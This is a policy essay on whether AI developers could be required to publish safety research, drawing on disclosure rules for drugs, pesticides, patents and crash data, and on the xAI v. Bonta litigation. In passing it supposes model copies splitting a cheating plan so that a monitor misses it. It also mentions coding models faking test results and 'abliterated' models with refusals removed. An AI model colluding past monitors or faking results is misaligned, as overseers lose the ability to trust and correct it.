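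A 2007 American law requires sponsors to register most clinical trials after Phase I on a public website and to report the results within a year of collecting the data on the main outcome. A regulation that took effect in 2017 extended the reporting of results to unapproved products. To limit competitive harm, it lets a company that is still seeking approval delay its results for up to two more years. If the product is approved sooner, the company must report within 30 days. Rivals therefore learn early that a trial exists but may not see its results until three years after the data are collected.

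In a 2020 paper in The Lancet, Nicholas DeVito and two colleagues at Oxford measured how often sponsors of clinical trials reported their results as US law requires. Of 4,209 trials due to report, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, so fear of competitors was probably not the main reason for failing to comply. The government could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined any.

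Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied 10,637 Phase II projects to compare how often companies dropped a project with and without recent news that a competitor had dropped one.

| The competitor's failed project | Effect on how often companies dropped their own |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Rose 18% |
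| Same disease, different mechanism | No change on average |

In spring 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug and cited that failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another similar drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

Krieger roughly estimates that, without news of this kind, companies would have continued Phase II projects for another 1,683 quarters in total. He estimates that the news redirected more than $2 billion in research spending. He assumes that companies would have started the same projects either way, and his estimate can't show whether they were right to stop.

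Rivals sometimes responded to little more than the news that a project had ended. Krieger notes that detailed findings might come out years later or not at all.

But Krieger measured how rivals responded to news of a failed drug and didn't measure how much the company that disclosed the failure lost by doing so. That company had already given up on the drug, and its rivals might spend the money they saved on diseases it had no interest in. AI developers mostly sell general-purpose models to the same customers, so a rival's savings are more likely to go into a competing product.

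Disclosure may also have encouraged research. Projects with many competitors using the same mechanism were 24% more likely to end at any given point in Phase II. Krieger thinks this suggests that companies start riskier projects when they expect to get early warning from others' results. An AI developer might likewise try a doubtful safety method if it knew it would hear promptly about similar attempts elsewhere.

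### What a company must prove to keep a report confidential

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, holds much more detailed documents than a trial website does. Under the EU's rules on access to documents, it may release the reports a company submitted to get a product approved.

PTC Therapeutics and companies in the Merck group went to court to stop the European Medicines Agency (EMA) from releasing reports on products it had already approved. PTC objected to the release of the main clinical report on Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The Merck companies, including MSD Animal Health, objected to the release of toxicology reports on Bravecto, which treats ticks and fleas in dogs, according to Mills & Reeve's *No general presumption of confidentiality*. The EMA had redacted some passages, but the companies wanted it to presume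 that the entire reports were confidential.

The companies lost their case against the EMA in January 2020. The court held that the agency could examine each document and did not have to presume it was confidential, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020). Before the agency decides, a company that wants to protect a passage must identify it, describe the data and explain how disclosure would specifically harm its business. A general warning that competitors might misuse the data is not enough. The question was close, since the court's adviser, Advocate General Hogan, had taken a different view, according to Bristows' *The Court of Justice confirms the EMA's approach to transparency*.

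PTC and MSD lost largely because they had not explained the harm in enough detail, so the judgment doesn't show that publication was harmless to them. The competitive objection in AI could be handled the same way. A developer could keep the design of a monitor secret by pointing to the relevant pages and explaining how a rival would use them, but it could not withhold the whole report because competition in AI is fierce. Under California's law the developer makes its own redactions, whereas the European approach would need an agency with enough technical staff to judge the developer's explanation.

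### Pesticides and payment for safety data

Pesticide makers must give the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data before they can sell a product. Boyd recounts in *Health and Safety Data* that they argued these data were trade secrets and that the government should pay if it took them. For a time, lawsuits over the definition of a trade secret effectively stopped the EPA from releasing the data or using them to assess a competitor's product, according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice.

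In 1978 Congress changed pesticide law to let the EPA release all health, safety and environmental data, even if this might reveal trade secrets, according to the Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw. The Department of Justice told the court that formulas and manufacturing processes were still protected. The EPA also may not knowingly give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the company that submitted them agrees.

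The law has separate rules for reading the data and relying on them. A company that wants to sell a copy of an existing pesticide would rather cite the original safety tests than repeat them. PastPaperHero's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co., 467 U.S. 986 (1984)* summarises the terms. For a new active ingredient, the original company has exclusive use of its data for ten years. A competitor can rely on other data during a 15-year period only if it offers to pay. If the two companies can't agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it.

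If the tests cost $9 million and two competitors want to rely on them, an arbitrator might divide the cost equally, so that each of the three companies ends up paying $3 million. Basing the price on cost largely avoids the problem of a leading company exaggerating its losses, because receipts can show what it spent. But the payments would not compensate the original company for customers it loses to the two new products. The ten years of exclusive use do more to protect it against that loss.

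Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation if it had explicitly promised to keep data confidential and then used or released them. A company that submitted data after 1978 knew the terms in advance and could not expect more secrecy than the law offered.

This scheme's effect on research is hard to isolate because Congress changed the rules on disclosure, exclusive use and payment at the same time. The clearest result is that the EPA could release data that the courts had kept confidential.

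The payment works because a pesticide maker must ask the EPA for permission to sell, so the agency knows whose data it is relying on. An American AI developer needs no such permission, so if it copied a published monitor for internal use, nobody outside the company might find out. A regulator could add up what companies spend on safety research and require those that spend little to pay into a common fund, but it could not easily charge them for each method they used.

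### Publishing patent applications after 18 months

A patent application describes an invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it. Until 2000, the American patent office made applications public only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. It never published applications that it rejected or that inventors withdrew.

The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the patent office to publish applications 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had told the Senate that early publication would harm inventors and stifle the flow of new inventions. As concessions, the final act let inventors opt out if they did not seek patents abroad, and let them later claim reasonable royalties from anyone who used the invention between publication and the grant of the patent.

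*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) tested the act's effects using 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003, each of which had a twin at the European Patent Office. The European office had been publishing applications after 18 months since the 1970s, so the act changed the treatment of only the American twin. If American patents started to attract more attention than their European twins after the act, earlier publication was the likely reason.

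Later patents cited the American ones 14.7% more often over ten years, and the first few citations arrived 25 to 29% sooner. There were fewer pairs of nearly identical patents, and inventors abandoned fewer applications, which suggests companies were wasting less effort on work others had already done. In the version published in 2023, the researchers estimate that the act brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half.

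They also found no sign that companies did less research. Publication sped up most in fields where the office had been slow to publish patents. For every 16 months sooner that patents came out, companies raised their research spending by about 4%, roughly what the researchers would expect from raising the American tax credit for research from 20% to at least 26%. This estimate compares companies by how much faster disclosure became in their fields, so it includes both what they gained from reading other companies' patents and what they lost by disclosing their own, and some could still have lost on balance.

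Citations increased most in fields where many inventors opted out of early publication, presumably because they valued secrecy. If AI is similar, the safety work that developers most want to keep secret may also be the work others would use most.

Compulsory publication also helped some inventors. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that after the act, biomedical inventions were licensed about ten months sooner. Publication lets potential buyers learn about an invention earlier, so they can make an offer earlier.

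These results contradict the laureates' prediction, and they come from the best-designed study in any of the four industries. But the act made inventors publish earlier while leaving their patent rights in place. A competitor that read an application early could still owe royalties for using the invention. An AI developer forced to publish an unpatented training method couldn't claim royalties, so the study can't show that research would continue under such a mandate.

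### Self-driving cars

Self-driving car companies have little comparable protection for their crash data. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from different organisations in 2023 about why companies don't share records of crashes and near-crashes. Many of the usual explanations, such as privacy and file size, turned out to be secondary, since the companies already blurred faces and had the tools to handle large files.

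The interviewees worried more about what the data would reveal. The choice of incidents shows what a company considers dangerous. The format and labels give clues about its sensors and the structure of its models, and may expose unreleased prototypes. The failures show where its cars are weak and what its engineers are trying to fix. Sharing could also raise awkward questions about who was legally responsible for a crash.

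Finding useful incidents is expensive too. One interviewee's company had 600 to 700 people labelling data in the United States. Another company could not quickly search its records for the 20 situations that were hardest for its vehicles. Once that work is done, a labelled set of near-crashes is close to a finished training set, as a suite of hacking tests is in AI.

The interviewees knew this was wasteful. One described the many cars driving around the San Francisco Bay Area to collect the same data again and again. But many believed their own company led the field in some part of the work, and one observed that every company seemed to think it had a unique advantage. The companies can't all be as far ahead as they think, and they have little chance of finding out while they keep their data private. Interviews with twelve people recruited through the researchers' own contacts can explain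 why companies are reluctant to share, but they can't show how much business a company would lose by sharing.

The main American disclosure rule for automated driving requires much less than some people feared. Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it publishes the reports. A company can claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. For years Tesla kept its written accounts confidential, while Waymo made its own public.

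Those claims protect the companies but make the reports less useful for safety. A reader may learn that a car hit a cyclist but not what the car was doing or whether its software should have handled the situation. Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies shared little beyond what regulators required, and that even the best public crash datasets lacked detailed records of how the vehicles moved. An AI law that let developers redact the cause of an incident could produce similarly uninformative reports.

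The researchers suggest that companies share driving situations without sharing their data. A company could add a dangerous junction to a common simulator, and others could test their cars there without learning how the first company's model works. Similarly, an AI developer could publish the kind of task on which its monitor failed, so that others could build similar tasks to check their own monitors. One interviewee's company was trying federated learning, in which a shared model learns from each company's data without the data leaving the company. That would be harder for frontier AI developers because the shared model could become a valuable product.

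### Evidence that disclosure can discourage innovation

Patent publication seems to have encouraged research, but a study of company accounts suggests that compulsory financial reporting discouraged it at many firms. In the European Union, limited companies must publish financial statements, though each country can exempt smaller private firms from much of this. The size limits differ, so the same industry may face strict reporting rules in one country and lenient ones in another. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) used these differences to study how reporting affects innovation.

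Where disclosure rules covered another 10% of an industry's firms, the share of firms that innovated was about 5% lower. If 40 of every 100 firms would otherwise have introduced something new, about 38 still did. The average firm also spent less on innovation, but the industry's total spending did not fall, because a few firms, mostly large ones, spent more.

Breuer and colleagues ran a second test in Germany, which hardly enforced its reporting rules until 2007. After enforcement began, total spending on innovation did fall in the affected local markets, mainly in small niches with only one or two firms. They think the accounts showed large competitors which niches were profitable. They also found that firms developed fewer innovations of their own, while the number of imitations did not fall.

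Financial accounts contain profits and strategy, not technical methods. The largest firms had to report under every version of the rules, so the shift towards large firms may come partly from how the law treated small ones, as the researchers acknowledge. The study still shows that an industry can maintain its total research spending while many of the firms that had to disclose do less research.

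In the earlier game, the follower gained at the leader's expense because the leader had more research to reveal. In Europe, the gains seem to have gone to firms better able to exploit what they read, which is also a warning for AI. If a small frontier developer published an excellent oversight method, Google could probably apply it to more models and sell it to more customers than the inventor could. Limiting the law to large companies, as the states do with their heaviest duties, would protect start-ups but not a developer just above the limit.

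### How closely the cases match AI

The drug, pesticide and patent rules all let competitors read information they could not freely use. Crash data have no such protection, and neither do most AI methods. The ratings in this table's last row are based on the estimates and examples discussed earlier, and the other ratings are rough judgements.

| Industry | How long a firm's lead tends to last | What stops rivals from exploiting a disclosure | Can a firm publish safety findings without the design? |
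|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Years | Patents and limits on copycat makers' use of trial data | Mostly, and patents often reveal the design anyway |
| Pesticides | Years | Patents, exclusive use of safety data, then payment | Mostly |
| Patented inventions | Varies widely | The patent, and royalties for use before it is granted | No, because the application must explain the invention |
| Self-driving cars | Unclear | Mainly secrecy | Often not, if the data are detailed |
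| Frontier AI | Often months, sometimes longer | Mainly secrecy | Usually for test results, rarely for training methods |

Some of these protections are unsuitable for AI because developers' leads are short. A drug company that waits three years to report a trial may still have many years of patented sales ahead, but an AI developer that waited that long would be describing a model it had long since replaced, and other companies might have repeated its mistake several times. Even the 18-month delay for patent applications would outlast many AI leads. An embargo of a few months, as in the earlier calculation, is a closer equivalent for AI.

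Stronger patents would not solve the problem either. A patent holder would struggle to detect a rival using its training method inside the rival's own data centre. A patent would also let a developer stop competitors from using a safety method, although publication is largely meant to get them to use it. Payment modelled on the pesticide law would fit that aim better, if a regulator could find out who had used which method.

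Governments have made drug and pesticide companies publish safety findings for decades, and those companies still develop new products. That record is fairly encouraging for the disclosure of AI test results, which are the AI findings most easily compared with drug and pesticide data. A detailed monitor or a labelled set of failures is more like a car company's crash data, because the same material improves both safety and the product.

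Drug and pesticide companies also have to run safety tests to sell their products, so they can't respond to a disclosure rule by skipping the tests. The state AI laws require large developers to assess some risks, but none requires them to look for better ways to train or monitor their models. A developer could legally drop that research if a disclosure mandate made it less profitable.

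## Whether a rule could bind every frontier developer

A uniform rule makes up for what a developer discloses only if its rivals publish comparable work. Rivals could avoid doing so by staying below the law's thresholds, redacting the useful passages, hiding studies from the regulator or persuading a court to block the law. Companies that complied fully would then give away more research than they received.

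### Companies below the thresholds

California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws modelled on it impose their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies whose models exceed SB 53's computing threshold have lighter duties, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

Other laws set their scope differently. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. AB 2013, a separate California law on training data, has no company-size threshold, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). It applies to individuals as well as companies, and it covers free products.

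| Law | Computing threshold | Revenue threshold | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, full duties | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million | Developers below either threshold |
| SB 53, lighter duties | 10²⁶ operations | None | Developers of smaller models |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10²⁵ operations | None | Most developers of smaller models |
| AB 2013 | None | None | Some security, aircraft and defence systems |

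A revenue threshold does not cover a well-funded company that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without releasing a product. A company like that could train the world's largest model and still be exempt from SB 53's heaviest duties, while reading everything its competitors had to publish.

A computing threshold misses companies that do more with less. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), with 37 billion parameters active at a time. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took

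6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a thirtieth of California's threshold. Leading Chinese models have probably grown a good deal since then, and some may now be above it. But a company that distils a stronger model can still get much of its ability for less computing power.

The California Legislature recognised part of this problem in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. Those findings concern danger, but a company can take business from its rivals long before its models are dangerous. A threshold based on model performance would fit the uniform-rule argument better, although applying it would require testing each new model.

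### Developers in China

SB 53 could apply to a Chinese company that offered a large enough model to Californians, but the state would struggle to collect a fine if the company had no offices or money in the United States. It could do even less about a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to disclose information to regulators but do not require anybody to publish safety research. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms if it offers a service to the public that could influence opinion. Regulators can also make the company explain how its algorithms work and describe the sources, size and types of its training data, but they must keep its trade secrets confidential. AB 2013 makes American companies publish summaries of much the same information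 about their training data.

Chinese developers seem to publish more about methods than about safety when publication is voluntary. DeepSeek's first paper on R1 was open about training methods. The company added a detailed account of safety tests to the version that *Nature* published in September 2025, after peer review. ByteDance has recently set up an alignment and preparedness team to investigate risks from more capable models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. These are only two companies, and it is unclear whether ByteDance's team will publish its findings.

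Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier to use what American companies publish. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed closed American ones by just over four months. A mandate that covered only American companies would give these competitors free safety methods and any commercial value those methods had.

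But businesses around the world run Chinese models on their own computers, so people outside China also benefit if those models become safer. In the earlier game, a competitor that reads but does not publish could lower the payoff of each of two complying developers by 5, turning a gain of 3 into a loss of 2. If that competitor used what it read to make its models safer, and this was worth at least 2 to each complying developer, they would at least break even. Nobody has measured the competitive loss or the safety benefit.

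The safety benefit also depends on which method is published. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, and some people distribute "abliterated" versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. A better way to train refusals would therefore do little to stop a determined attacker. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because the attacker would have to teach the model what it never learned. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports AB 2013, thinks this is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). Publishing a data-filtering method could do a lot of good abroad, but it would also show competitors how the publisher cleans its data, which some companies consider a valuable secret.

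American developers have a commercial interest in this trade-off. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic warned US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, which are undercutting them on price. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thought many of the companies' safety concerns were genuine, but that governments should not let them form "a safety cartel". A company may be right that disclosure would help China, but it usually also wants to keep the same information from its American competitors.

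Putting Chinese developers under the same duties would require the Chinese government's agreement, as the AI Futures Project's Plan A assumes. Without that agreement, the argument for a uniform rule is strongest for findings that make foreign models safer but not much more competitive.

### What a company can black out

A company covered by the law can still withhold information by calling it a trade secret. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) explains that almost any information qualifies if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy makes it commercially valuable. That can include knowledge of what doesn't work, or even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular ability. A developer could make such a claim for nearly any kind of safety finding.

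In September 2025, Hattingh wrote about bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan as they were then drafted. He imagined a developer that invents an efficient safety test which a competitor could copy if it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole description, leaving readers unable to judge how good the test was. It could also redact merely embarrassing information if it had an arguable claim to secrecy, because the bills set up no process for testing such claims.

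California's final law addresses this only in part. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify what it removes and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could check that text. Hattingh does not list a duty to keep it among the safeguards in the drafts.

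A mid-2025 draft of SB 53 required yearly audits by independent third parties, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex, but the final law doesn't. Illinois does require an audit. Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle a disputed claim of secrecy.

He proposes two remedies, neither of which California adopted. One is a public-interest exception, which would bar a developer from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still withhold the information for other reasons, such as national security.

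The other remedy is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and the reasons for them to the state's attorney general, who could challenge them. The developer could then defend its claim or suggest another way to disclose the information, before publishing a corrected version. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already allow such challenges, and members of the public can petition for one.

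In the earlier example, a monitor missed much of the cheating when several copies of a model split the plan among themselves. If such cheating could lead to a catastrophe, the company would probably have to publish the failure rate under the exception and explain how the copies got past the monitor, but it could still keep most of the design secret.

Without such limits, the most secretive company gains the most. In the earlier game, two identical developers each get 3 if both publish. Suppose A publishes its whole finding and B redacts part of its own. If redaction reduces the finding's benefits and costs by the same proportion, their payoffs are as follows.

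| Share of its finding that B redacts | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| A quarter | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Half | 0 | 4.5 |
| All | −3 | 6 |

If B redacts more than half, A is worse off than with no law. A can protect itself by redacting too, but if both redact everything, they end up where they would be without the law. A loose exemption therefore recreates the collective-action problem the rule was supposed to solve.

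Redaction can also improve the rule if every developer uses it the same way. Suppose both developers could remove exactly the parts that help a competitor commercially and keep everything that matters for safety. Each would get 2 from its own finding and 2 from the other's, for a total of 4, which is more than full publication gives them. The leader in safety research, which lost 3 under a uniform rule, would also get 4. Real findings, especially training methods, can seldom be divided so neatly, but the calculation is a good reason to have one strict standard for redactions, applied by somebody outside the companies.

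### Research that the regulator never sees

A regulator may not know that a study exists if the company never writes it up, whereas readers can at least see a redaction. The company could also call the study capability research. For example, a team that studies how often a coding model fakes its test results could say, partly correctly, that it was working on product reliability.

A law could reduce relabelling if it defined safety research by what a study measures. Any study of whether a model deceives its users would then count, regardless of which team did it or why. A definition this broad would also cover more commercially valuable work, so companies would have more reason to redact.

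Registration would help a regulator identify studies that go unpublished. As in drug trials, a developer would tell the regulator what it planned to test before starting, and would later have to report the result or explain why there was none. Suppose a company does 100 safety studies, registers 60 and publishes 45 of those. The regulator could ask about the 15 registered studies that were not published, but it would not know about the 40 unregistered ones.

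Those 40 are a bigger problem in AI than in medicine. A drug trial needs patients, doctors and usually a hospital, so many outsiders know about it. An AI researcher can run an experiment in an afternoon on the company's own computers, and may try dozens of variations before deciding one is worth calling a study. Registering all of them would waste a lot of time. A sensible law would require registration only for studies above a certain size and for any test the company uses to decide whether a model is safe to release.

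A public register would also show competitors what each company was working on. The regulator could keep entries confidential until the results came out. SB 53 already treats incident reports in a similar way. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the act exempts these reports from California's public-records law and directs state agencies to be mindful of the risk of exposing trade secrets.

Even a good register needs enforcement, as the many late reports of American drug trials show.

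Auditors could look for studies that developers fail to register. Suppose a developer hides 5 of its 100 studies and an auditor examines 20 of the 100 at random. The auditor has a 68% chance of finding at least one hidden study. In the earlier game, a developer gained 3 by withholding a finding, so hiding five would earn it 15. If it were fined 23 when caught, it would lose on average by hiding them.

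An auditor who chooses studies from a list can find hidden ones only if they are on it, and a company that draws up the list could leave them out. Auditors should therefore start from records that the company keeps for other reasons, such as its logs of computing use. A long training experiment is hard to hide because it uses a lot of computing power, but a few hundred test prompts would look like ordinary use of the model. Auditors would also need the right to ask for more, as METR and Redwood did when they noticed gaps in OpenAI's transcripts.

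Employees are most likely to know about a hidden study. SB 53 strengthens protection for employees who report AI safety violations, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A publication mandate would need to make clear that hiding a study counts as a violation. It should also protect conversations with auditors, which OpenAI's October dismissals may have discouraged.

SB 53 already gives developers one reason not to hide unfavorable findings, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Kilpatrick Townsend notes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that called a risk low while hiding a study that suggested otherwise might break this rule. But the rule doesn't stop a company from keeping a useful method to itself, because staying silent about the method misleads nobody.

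Detection is therefore likely to work best for large studies and for tests that affect a release. Small experiments and clever methods will be easier to hide, and companies that hide them will gain an advantage over those that don't.

### What xAI told the court

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has already raised the competitive objection in court in xAI v. Bonta, a challenge to California's AB 2013. The law requires AI developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was, whether the company bought or licensed it and whether anyone cleaned it. xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary the next day.

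In January, xAI asked for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing the law until the court had decided the case. It argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how the company trains its models. For example, it said, many developers might get legal data from the courts' own websites, but one that found a less obvious source would have an advantage until it had to name that source. xAI also argued that competitors could use the size of its datasets to work out what they lacked, and its cleaning methods to learn which data it considered most useful. It said customers care far more about how well a model performs than about its training data.

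Supporters of the law think it requires much less than that. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label. The summaries published so far partly support this view. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's lists broad categories such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and that xAI's is similarly general. A competitor could have guessed most of this. But California hasn't yet established how much detail the law requires, so these summaries can't show that more detailed ones would be harmless.

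### What the judge decided

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction. xAI had claimed that California was taking its trade secrets without paying for them. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), the judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026).

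xAI also argued that the law violated its right to free speech by forcing it to publish. The judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers choose between products. Governments have more freedom to regulate this kind of speech. California would have to show that its law directly advances a substantial public interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point but not a likelihood, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He also wanted more evidence before deciding whether the law was too vague.

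The judge found that xAI had not shown it would probably win, so AB 2013 stays in force while the case continues. The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) that he did not rule that the law was constitutional. He also didn't find that the summaries were harmless to xAI or contained no trade secrets. The company could still bring evidence about its own data and win.

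xAI appealed in March. In its reply brief in September, it argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports. Its decision will concern the injunction, and the lower court has paused the rest of the case until then.

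### What this means for a mandate on safety research

The March ruling gives more support to a law requiring developers to publish results than to one requiring them to publish methods. Customers can use a monitor's failure rate to choose between models, so it resembles the summaries that the judge treated as commercial speech. Few customers would learn much from the monitor's code. A state that required developers to publish the code would probably have to defend the law on public safety grounds, and a court might ask why giving the code to an evaluator wouldn't be enough.

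A developer could also make a stronger property claim than xAI did. xAI lost partly because it described its secrets in general terms. A company with a valuable training method that nobody else used could name the method, show what it had cost and explain how a competitor would use it. The argument that the rule is too vague might also be stronger, because "safety research" is harder to define than "dataset".

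Hattingh warns that today's laws could make such claims harder to defeat later. Since the Monsanto case on pesticide data, much has depended on whether a company could reasonably expect its information to stay secret. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a state law on publishing tobacco ingredients. Nobody had explicitly promised the companies secrecy, but the court pointed to the long American tradition of letting them keep their ingredients secret. If states let AI developers redact any trade secret for years, the developers could argue that they had come to rely on that protection.

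A state can reduce this risk by adopting a public-interest exception early, before companies have come to expect secrecy. It can also offer something in return for disclosure, such as protection from some lawsuits, or provide a way to claim compensation. A voluntary exchange would be legally safer but less uniform, because the most secretive companies could decline it.

The effect of a ruling for xAI would also depend on its scope. The company is challenging the law mainly as it applies to its own data, so a narrow victory might free xAI while OpenAI and Anthropic, which have already posted their summaries, remained bound. xAI would then have the advantage that a uniform rule is meant to prevent. A broader victory would treat the companies more equally, but Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, expects that it could weaken transparency laws across the country.
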